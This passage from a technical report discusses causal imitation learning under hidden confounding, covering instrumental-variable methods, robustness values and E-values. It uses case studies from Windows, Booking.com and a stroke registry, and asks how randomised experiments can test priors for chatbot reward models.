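Unlike a preference log, a log of demonstrations often records only what people did, with no judgement of the result. In the approval example, every draw of the bias parameters had to reproduce the logged approval rates. A log without outcomes has no such rates, so the assumed effect of the hidden confounder on success comes entirely from the prior. Some logs of operator decisions contain outcomes, as in the bail and intensive-care studies, and the methods from those studies apply to such logs.

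Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the log cannot determine any policy's expected reward if nobody has specified the reward. In their example, drones film cars on a motorway, and the reward is an unknown number α times the distance to the car in front. The footage would be the same for every α, including negative values. Developers therefore usually assume that the expert performs well and look for a policy that does at least as well. The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation.

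### A tail light and a gust of wind

Copying an expert fails in different ways depending on whether the expert could see the confounder. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the expert could see it. The car in front slows down half the time. The driver behind sees its tail light, accelerates only when the light is off, and succeeds every time. A clone trained on drone footage that doesn't show the light learns only that drivers accelerate half the time. It accelerates as often as the driver but at random, so it succeeds half the time.

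Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimises a policy for it, does no better here. Every action in the footage ended well because the driver always chose the right one. A standard learner would therefore rate any policy as equal to the driver's, including one that always accelerates, which also succeeds only half the time.

For a confounder that the expert cannot see, imagine a pilot keeping a drone above a mark. When the drone is s metres to the right, the pilot steers it s metres back. A gust that the pilot cannot measure has caused part of this drift and is still pushing. Let s = w + u, where w is drift from before the gust and u is the gust's contribution, and suppose the two are independent and vary equally. If the gust adds another u while the pilot steers, the recorded movement is

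a = −s + u

On average, half of any drift comes from the gust, so a drone that is 1 metre off moves back only 0.5 metres in the log. A clone would learn to correct half the drift. If the gust instead added 3u, the drone would move 0.5 metres further away on average, and the clone would learn to steer in the wrong direction.

These problems need opposite remedies. The learner should recover as much information about the tail light as possible, because the driver's reaction to it is part of the skill, but the learner should remove the gust's effect on the movement, which is not part of the pilot's rule.

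### When a learner can match the expert

According to Bareinboim and colleagues, cloning matches the expert if there is no hidden confounder and the learner receives every recorded variable that the expert responded to. They also give a broader condition, which requires a causal diagram showing which variables influence which. For each action, at least one of the following must hold:

- The action no longer affects the result once the learned policy takes the later actions.
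- The learner's inputs block every link between the action and the result other than the action's own effect.

An early mistake can be harmless if later actions make up for it. Using a recorded variable as an input can create a new bias if two hidden causes both influence that variable, because doing so can link the causes.

The condition is also necessary for cloning if the learner may use everything recorded before each action. When no choice of inputs satisfies it, the clone will fall short in some environment that fits the diagram, such as the tail-light example. This claim uses the definition of imitability in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022), under which a policy must reproduce the expert's results in every environment that fits the diagram.

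A clone can fail badly in one environment and still perform close to the expert in a typical one. Bareinboim and colleagues generated 10,000 random environments for each of four diagrams with two actions. In the three diagrams where matching the expert was possible, clones with the right inputs differed from the expert by 0.04% to 0.05% on average, while clones with the wrong inputs differed by up to 0.27%. In the diagram where matching was impossible, the average difference was 0.19%, compared with half the reward in the tail-light example.

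This experiment resembles a Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis, since each random environment is a draw from a prior. But the prior was chosen for convenience, and the environments did not have to reproduce any particular log. The experiment probably also understates the danger of hidden confounding, because real experts pay attention to hidden information when it matters, whereas in a random environment that information matters only by chance.

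Additional knowledge can make imitation possible where the diagram alone does not. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) considers confounders that have no influence in some recorded contexts. The developer can sometimes estimate an action's effect in those contexts and use that estimate in the others. Knowledge about the reward can also let a learner outperform the expert. In a version of the motorway example without confounding, the driver slips 10% of the time and a clone copies the slips. A learner that is also given information about which outcomes are better avoids the slips.

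In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use partial identification when the causal structure is not available. They present two algorithms whose policies are guaranteed to achieve the expert's performance. This guarantee cannot cover every confounded log. For example, a policy without information about a car's tail light cannot match a driver who sees it.

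### Causal confusion and later work

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a related mistake. A standard example is a self-driving car whose camera image includes a dashboard light that is on while the driver brakes. Braking lasts for several frames, so the light predicts that the driver will keep braking. A cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when there is a hazard, and then it may never start braking. De Haan and colleagues observed the problem in natural settings but tested their solution only in simpler synthetic ones.

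The hazard was visible in the image, so the clone had relied on the wrong recorded variable. Later researchers studied variables missing from the log. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) recounts what Ortega and colleagues (2021) called causal delusion, in which a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence about a hidden context. For example, a chatbot trained on text by writers who looked up facts before answering confidently might begin a confident answer and then continue as if it had looked up the facts too.

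Swamy and colleagues (2022) studied disturbances that affect two consecutive actions, and two research groups extended this work in 2025. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combined earlier work based on causal diagrams with newer forms of inverse reinforcement learning. On long tasks in confounded environments, its algorithms did much better than earlier causal methods and sometimes surpassed the expert, while methods that did not account for confounding learned nothing useful. The approach still depends on finding recorded variables that block the confounding.

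### Using the past as an instrument

An instrument can remove confounding even when no recorded variable blocks it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner might conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs are an instrument because they change the price but affect sales only through it.

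In a log of demonstrations, the aim is to learn how the situation affects the expert's action, so the instrument has to shift the situation. In the drone example, the earlier drift w can serve as the instrument. When w is 1 metre larger, s is 1 metre larger and the drone moves 1 metre further back on average. Dividing the change in the action (−1) by the change in s (1) gives the pilot's true rule of full correction, whether the gust adds u or 3u.

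Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, handle both kinds of confounder at once. They write the recorded action at step t as

a_t = π_E(s_t, v_t) + ε_t

where π_E is the expert's rule, v_t is what only the expert sees, and ε_t is a disturbance that nobody sees. The learner has the history h_t, which consists of all recorded states up to now and all earlier actions. Its best substitute for the expert's rule is π_h(h_t), the expert's average intended action given that history. Ordinary copying learns something else:

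E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[ε_t | h_t]

The last term is the bias, and it is usually not zero because recent states and actions carry traces of the disturbance. If disturbances k steps apart are independent, the history up to step t − k contains no information about ε_t. Averaging over everything that happened since then removes the bias:

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to generate the last k steps from the older history, then trains a policy to predict the expert's actions from these generated steps. The older history serves as the instrument and also provides information about v_t.

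The tests of DML-IL used simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper. The pricing expert knew the seasonal demand but not the operating costs. In the robot tasks, the expert knew a changing target speed that was missing from the log, and noise resembling wind affected both states and actions. Each method learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps.

DML-IL earned the highest reward in all four environments. In ticket pricing, behavioral cloning scored close to a random policy, even when given the full history. ResiduIL, an instrumental-variable method from Swamy and colleagues that ignores what only the expert sees, scored between cloning and DML-IL. DML-IL's advantage shrank as disturbances lasted longer, and when disturbances lasted 20 steps, DML-IL and ResiduIL scored about the same in ticket pricing.

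The robot tests suited a method that uses history, because Shao and colleagues divided each recorded change in position by the target speed, so a learner could infer the speed from past positions. A learner may not be able to infer an operator's private knowledge from past data in the same way.

They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the expert over T steps:

shortfall ≤ T²(c·e·ν + 2δ)

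Here e is the error in fitting the equation above, ν grows as the instrument gets weaker, c depends on the distribution of the disturbance, and δ measures how much the history leaves unknown about v_t. More data can reduce e but not δ. The limit is also loose for long tasks. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the shortfall over 500 steps cannot exceed 500, so the limit is informative only when the part in brackets is below 0.002.

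### Assumptions in place of a prior

DML-IL needs no prior distribution because it makes fixed assumptions. The disturbance must be additive in the action, disturbances at least k steps apart must be independent, and the older history must have no direct effect on the action. Shao and colleagues note that without additive disturbances, one can generally only calculate bounds. They consider the method unsuitable for much of healthcare, where confounding is often more complicated.

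Developers cannot generally verify k from the log. Shao and colleagues tested how much a wrong value matters by having the algorithm assume a value below the true one, which was 10. In these tests, a score of 1 matches an expert working without disturbances, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Assumed k | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
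| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The Half Cheetah scores hardly changed until k fell from 6 to 5, when they halved. Ticket pricing results got worse much sooner. Assuming too large a k keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. In effect, k is a bias parameter, so an analyst could put a prior on it and retrain the policy for each draw instead of relying on one value.

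Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to choose the instrument from the data. For each past state, their method, C2L, chooses a function of the current state and subtracts it from the expert's action, so that the remainder averages zero at every value of that past state. It then tests whether the remainder is independent of the past state and, if so, accepts that state as an instrument.

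Invalid instruments also pass this test in a linear model where all the noise is normally distributed, so the method relies on non-normal noise or suitable nonlinear relationships. Some of the information therefore comes from the form of the model, as with the humps in a distribution of scores. A state that is too recent can also pass the test because there are too few demonstrations to detect the dependence.

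Zeng and colleagues tested C2L on a simulated moon lander and two simulated robots, with disturbances lasting three to seven steps. With enough demonstrations, it chose a valid instrument more than 80% of the time for the lander and about 90% of the time for the robots. The resulting policies beat cloning and two earlier instrument methods. They did so even without confounding, especially with few demonstrations, so part of their advantage must come from something other than correcting for confounding. C2L does not model information that only the expert has, and Zeng and colleagues expect it to do worse when the pattern of confounding changes over time.

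These methods fit steering, dosing and pricing better than writing. A disturbance added to an action has no obvious meaning when the action is text. In addition, someone writing an answer for a chatbot to imitate reads the whole conversation, so earlier turns affect the answer directly and are not valid instruments.

### What a Monte Carlo analysis would need

For a confounder that the expert sees, the analyst first needs a model of what operators knew when they acted, including what was on their screens and what they remembered. The next step is a formula for the cost of not knowing it. Suppose drivers brake in 30% of a certain kind of recorded situation. A hidden hazard is present in a share q of those situations, and drivers brake with probability b when it is. Let g₁ be how much braking raises the chance of a safe trip when the hazard is present, and g₀ the same figure when it is absent.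 A clone that brakes 30% of the time regardless of the hazard falls short of the drivers by

q(b − 0.3)(g₁ − g₀)

If q is 0.2 and b is 0.9, the first part, q(b − 0.3), is 0.12. The clone's trips are then safe 6 percentage points less often if g₁ − g₀ is 0.5, but only 1.2 points less often if it is 0.1. Because drivers in the log brake only 30% of the time, the first part cannot exceed 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The log provides no information about g₁ − g₀. If the prior allows any value of g₁ − g₀ from 0 to 0.5, the shortfall for the same q and b ranges from 0 to 6 points, however many trips the log contains.

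Even the sign of g₁ − g₀ is an assumption. The difference can be zero or negative if operators respond to an irrelevant factor, or respond to a relevant one in the wrong direction, and a clone that ignores the factor then does as well as they do or better. Assuming that the operators are competent rules this out, but the log is not enough to confirm that they are.

The analysis needs fewer assumptions when the expert cannot see the disturbance. In the drone example, the clone learns to move the drone by −1 + cρ metres for each metre of drift. Here ρ is the share of the variation in drift that comes from the current gust, and c is how far the gust moves the drone during the correction for each metre it has already contributed. An analyst who estimates −0.5 from the log can draw c and ρ from priors and subtract their product. If c lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and ρ between 0.3 and 0.7, the corrected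 figure lies between −0.65 and −1.55. This gives a range for the pilot's rule without any assumption about success, which is enough if the developer only wants to match the pilot.

Both calculations cover a single step. For a sequence, the analyst has to draw a whole path of the confounder for each demonstration, because a confounder can persist across steps, as a driver's fatigue does for hours and a gust of wind does for seconds. The multi-step method of Rose and colleagues would need extending because it assumes that the confounder is fixed from the start. One option is a prior on the correlation between consecutive steps. If that correlation is 0.9 and decays geometrically, it is still 0.35 after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty, so a past state would never be a perfectly valid instrument. If operators gain experience or conditions change, the analyst also needs a prior on how the confounder's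 influence changes.

The analyst would then train a policy for each draw and run it in a simulator, because a cloned policy's mistakes lead to situations the expert never encountered. The simulator would have to include the hidden confounder and its effect on the results, both taken from the priors.

No published study appears to have applied Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding to demonstrations. Shao and colleagues mention sensitivity analysis as one way to check an instrument, but leave it to future work. The closest method based on priors is probably *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), which addresses experts who see more than the learner. For example, a fruit-picking robot may have to search for information that its human demonstrator already had, so no demonstration shows it how to search. The method starts with a prior on the reward and updates it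 using the demonstrations and a simulator. A second prior describes the penalty for exploring, and the robot uses both to balance exploration against copying. The method aims to choose a good policy, so it does not report how far a hidden confounder could have distorted what the robot learned.

A developer could get some of the evidence needed to set the priors by showing operators only the recorded information and asking what they would do. Comparing their answers with their decisions in the full situation would show how much they rely on information the log omits. The developer would need data on outcomes to tell whether relying on that information improves the results.

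## Checks against randomised experiments

A masking test compares one analysis of a log with another, and both can be wrong in the same way. A randomised experiment on the same question is a stronger check, because chance alone decides who gets which action. No published comparison with an experiment appears to have used Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis. The available comparisons used robustness values, E-values or fixed limits on the confounder's strength, so they test the Monte Carlo version only indirectly. All these methods rely on a judgement about how strong a hidden confounder could plausibly be. Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* that the probabilistic version typically requires justifying both the model of the confounder and the distributions placed on it.

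Medical research gives a rough idea of how often careful analyses of records match randomised trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* reviewed 106 pairs of a trial and an analysis of records designed to imitate it. The estimates agreed in 69% of pairs, and the correlation between them was 0.58. Ordinary log analyses, which aren't designed to imitate a trial, may well do worse.

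### A Windows feature released in two ways

In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, used the two releases to check whether an analysis of users who opted in could recover the experimental result. Their study is probably the closest published case to a chatbot developer's situation.

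The voluntary sample had 445,286 devices, of which 4.5% had the feature on. The experiment had 435,170, of which 2.6% received it at random. Microsoft keeps the feature secret, but it was meant to change one yes-or-no measure of performance, the targeted outcome. Young and Dillon also looked at a general performance score that the feature might affect by accident. People who had opted in used their devices more, averaging 54 hours over the two-week study compared with 38 for everyone else.

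Young and Dillon first dropped devices whose estimated chance of opting in was below 2.6%, about a third of the sample. They then adjusted for the recorded variables in five ways: linear regression, separate outcome models for the two groups, matching, weighting, and a doubly robust method that combines outcome models with weights.

| | General score | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | +0.21 | −43 points |
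| Voluntary users, no adjustment, all devices | +1.21 | −53 points |
| Voluntary users, doubly robust | +0.21 | −54 points |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |

The 95% intervals from all five methods contained the experimental result for the general score. But all five methods greatly overstated the effect on the targeted outcome, and adjustment made almost no difference.

Even the successful result depended on careful modelling. With poorly tuned machine-learning models, the doubly robust method did no better than a simple comparison of averages, and one random forest with default settings estimated an effect of −55 on the general score. These errors occurred with the same recorded variables, so a prior on a hidden confounder would not have accounted for them.

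Young and Dillon suspect that they lacked a variable specific to the targeted outcome. Among devices without the feature, almost 99% had the outcome, which leaves little room for a common hidden trait to matter. More likely, the devices of people who opted in responded differently to the feature, perhaps because those people used it more. If so, a bias formula with a single δ for both groups would have had the wrong form.

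### The robustness value

The sensitivity analysis in the Windows study uses a limit on the bias:

|bias| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden confounder would explain. C_D² measures how much the confounder would improve predictions of who takes the action. ρ is the correlation between the confounder's influences on the outcome and on the action, and S is a scale calculated from the log. The robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the action that the confounder would have to explain for the bias to be able to bring the estimate to zero, assuming the two shares are equal. Young and Dillon set ρ to 0.5.

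The correct estimate for the general score looked fragile, with a robustness value of 1.31%, while the wrong estimate for the targeted outcome looked solid, at 74.8%. This happened because a robustness value depends heavily on the size of the effect. The feature changed the general score by only 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak confounder could account for that change. It changed the targeted outcome so much that hardly any confounder could reduce the effect to zero, but that is little help in judging whether the true figure is 54 points or 43.

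To judge how strong a hidden confounder could plausibly be, Young and Dillon left out each recorded variable in turn. The strongest was total device use, at about 2.3% for the general score and 1.3% for opting in. A hidden confounder of that strength would change the sign of the general estimate if ρ were 0.5. But the measured ρ for device use was only about 0.1, and at that value the estimate would fall by roughly a quarter.

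For the targeted outcome, a confounder as strong as device use would move the estimate by about 1 point, but the actual error was 11 points. A confounder would have to explain between 15% and 26% of the remaining variation to account for the whole error, according to a rough calculation from the reported figures. An analyst who based a Monte Carlo prior on the recorded variables would therefore have reported an interval a few points wide around −54 that missed the true value.

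Among devices with the feature, the recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing. This was a warning sign, because adjusting for them could not have removed much bias. Young and Dillon recommend checking for this, and also asking what confounder would reduce the effect to a value that matters for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment, rather than to zero.

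Data from voluntary users were more useful for ranking. In the experiment, the feature lowered the targeted outcome by 46 points in the most affected group of devices and 23 in the least affected. The estimates from voluntary users, 56 and 41, ranked the two groups correctly. However, they were too high by 10 points in the first group and about 19 in the second, so subtracting the same bias from both would not have corrected them. These estimates could be adequate for a developer who only needs to know which users benefit most, but a reward model must also capture the sizes of the gaps.

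Sensitivity checks are sometimes more reliable than this. Young and Dillon note that in a well-known set of job-training data, the estimates that looked most fragile were sometimes the furthest from the experimental result. However, *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records* reports an E-value of only 1.98 for a diabetes drug's effect on mortality, yet its estimate for patients who would have qualified for the published trial met every prespecified criterion for agreement with that trial.

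### How Booking.com chose its limits

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Booking.com set limits on hidden confounding. The company wanted to know whether adding an extra product, such as a taxi transfer, to a hotel booking leads customers to make more hotel bookings over the next six months. The obvious confounder is loyalty, since loyal customers may buy more extras and return more often. The log covered more than 20 million trips but contained only proxies for loyalty.

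The team drew diagrams of the possible causes and chose recorded membership variables that resemble loyalty. They then estimated how much bias loyalty would create if it were as strong a confounder as those variables. They also tried stronger confounders, up to one as strong as all the loyalty proxies together, at which point the lower bound on the effect became negative. Data scientists and business experts judged a confounder that strong implausible and concluded that the effect was positive.

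No trial was available to check them. Bach and colleagues say that an experiment was infeasible because of its cost and the ethics of forcing products on customers, although they mention that the company could have randomly encouraged some customers to buy. For confidentiality, the published numbers come from simulated data, so they at least have a known answer:

| | Effect on later bookings |
|---|---|
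| Estimate ignoring hidden confounding | 0.123 |
| Lower bound, confounder as strong as membership | 0.084 |
| The same, allowing for sampling error | 0.071 |
| True effect in the simulation | 0.070 |

As Bach and colleagues observe, the lowest limit was closer to the truth than the original estimate, but the truth still fell just outside it. The preferred scenario allowed for a bias of 0.039, and the actual bias was 0.053, about a third larger. The robustness value of 5.4% correctly supported the simpler conclusion that the effect was positive. One simulated dataset can't show how often such limits fail, but a Monte Carlo prior capped at the strength of the membership variables would have had the same problem.

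### Stroke treatment and a fragile gain

The policies in the Windows and Booking.com studies made yes-or-no choices. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained a policy on a South Korean stroke registry with 129,033 patients. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals since April 2018. On arrival and again at discharge, the policy chose among six options that combined antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins. The reward depended mostly on the patient's disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6 and then divided by 6, so one point of disability changes the reward by 0.167.

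Rhee trained the policy with conservative Q-learning and estimated its value with a separate model. Sicker patients receive different treatment and also recover less well, so Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from pre-treatment data, subtracted the prediction from the reward, and trained again.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
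| Disability, plus a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability minus its prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability minus its prediction, plus the original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Disability and penalty, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

The clearest gain was 0.0101, only 6% of one point of disability, and it shrank to an insignificant 0.0025. When the outcome was disability after one year, a gain of 0.0133 became −0.0004. Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding, meaning that the reward reflects how ill patients were to begin with. Severity was recorded here, unlike the hidden confounder U.

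That explanation is incomplete. Subtracting a number fixed before treatment should lower the value of every policy equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Similarly, adding the same amount to every response to a prompt doesn't change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. The drop must come from something else, such as errors in the fitted values or the instability of retraining. The prediction used 743 variables and the policy only 421, so subtracting the prediction may also have adjusted for confounders that the policy's model left out. Any of these would be a good reason to distrust the original gain. Rhee estimates that the subtraction could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, which isn't enough to explain the drop.

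Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101 and concludes that E-values can't detect this problem. But Rhee calculates it with an unusual conversion, dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. This turns a gain of 6% of a disability point into a risk ratio of about 9.4, roughly Cornfield and colleagues' ratio for smoking and lung cancer. Under other assumptions about the standard error, the same gain has an E-value of 36 or 302. The result therefore reflects statistical precision more than resistance to confounding, and its failure is weak evidence about E-values calculated in the usual way.

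Nobody tested the learned policy in a trial, so the comparison with trial evidence is indirect. Rhee analysed recurrent strokes separately and found no significant reduction from statins, dual antiplatelet treatment or anticoagulants. In contrast, two large trials, CHANCE and POINT, had found that dual antiplatelet treatment prevents new strokes after a minor one. Rhee describes a lower death rate with this treatment in the registry as consistent with those trials, but the main benefit in the trials was fewer strokes. Among registry patients with an irregular heartbeat, those on anticoagulants had more recurrences, which Rhee attributes to confounding because they were sicker to begin with.

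A chatbot developer can use the test without accepting the theory behind it. The developer would predict approval from the prompt alone, subtract the prediction from the reward, and retrain. If the estimated improvement disappears, it was probably not real, but even if it remains, a hidden confounder could still have caused it.

### Testing a prior with a small experiment

Unlike a hospital, a chatbot developer can usually randomise easily. It can assign prompts to raters at random instead of letting them write their own, or it can let users ask what they like and randomly choose the style of the answer. The second option suits a log of ratings better, because users still judge answers to questions they care about.

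In the approval example, technical answers are 15 points ahead in the log. Suppose the developer randomises the style of 2,000 rated answers, half technical and half plain. If technical answers are 2 points ahead in this experiment, with a standard error of 2.2 points, then the gap in the log is about 13 points too large. The developer can weight each of the nine draws by how well its corrected gap fits the experiment. The two draws with a gap of zero together get 87% of the weight, the draw with a gap of 6 points gets almost 13%, and the other six together get less than 1%.

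If the experiment had instead shown technical answers 20 points behind, none of the draws would have come close to that result, and the developer would have had to discard the prior.

The experiment can't distinguish between the two leading draws, because both imply a bias of 15 points. One combines a strong trait (δ = 0.5) with a moderate difference in shares (0.3), and the other combines a weaker trait (δ = 0.3) with a larger difference in shares (0.5). The experiment therefore tests the prior on the total bias, but not the separate priors on δ, p₁ and p₀ that the developer might want to reuse for another topic.

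A small experiment also cannot confirm that the bias is small everywhere. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that without further assumptions, a test of whether the bias stays within given limits for every kind of case is no more likely to confirm this when it is true than when it is false. This is because a large bias could affect a group too small for the experiment to detect. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none. Rare kinds of response are a greater concern because training can make them common, as it did with the chatbot that learned to say goodbye.

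The theorem does not apply to the average bias, which an experiment can estimate with a precision limited only by its size. For individual cases, Fawkes and colleagues suggest assuming that the bias changes smoothly, so that similar cases have similar biases. They model the bias with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which also gives intervals for cases outside the experiment. The Gaussian process is itself a prior on the bias, and the intervals outside the experiment are only as reliable as the smoothness assumption.

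An experiment can also give a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest Λ in the marginal sensitivity model at which the worst-case range from the log includes the experimental result, much as Jin and colleagues did with the job-training data. In the approval example, the experimental gap of 2 points requires Λ to be at least 1.42, or about 1.27 after allowing for sampling error. This rules out a developer's claim that there is no hidden confounding.

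But the true strength of the hidden confounding can be far above this minimum. In the invented log of experts and lay users, even a perfect experiment would show only that Λ is at least 2.8, when its true value is 81. The range of win rates computed with a limit of 2.8 would still include the true one in that example, but the limit could be much too low for another pair of styles.

### When raters or prompts change

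To compare the log with the experiment, De Bartolomeis and colleagues assume that the action has the same average effect in both for people with the same recorded characteristics. They also require the log to cover every kind of person in the experiment. *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023) uses limited trial data to test jointly whether the log is free of hidden confounding and whether its results carry over to the trial. The developer cannot tell from a mismatch alone which assumption failed. If paid raters took part in the experiment and ordinary users produced the log, the results could differ simply because the groups have different tastes.

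The same problem arises when the mix of users changes over time. In the invented log, 10% of users are experts, and an experiment would correctly find that technical answers win 35% of the time. If the chatbot became popular with professionals and half its users were experts, technical answers would win 55% of the time and be the better choice, so the experiment's result would no longer apply. A developer who had recorded expertise could reweight the result, but we assume that nobody recorded it.

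Even when a developer randomises the answers, users still choose whether to rate them. If only 1% of answers receive a rating, the developer has to randomise about 200,000 answers to get 2,000 ratings, and the users who give those ratings are unusual. The experiment therefore has the same selection effect as the log, unless the developer asks a random sample of users for ratings and most of them reply.

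An experiment on the current chatbot's answers provides little evidence about answers that only a retrained chatbot would give. To check those, the developer has to show users the old or new version at random and compare the results. Keeping a small share of answers randomised after each release would also let the developer detect when a prior no longer fits the users.
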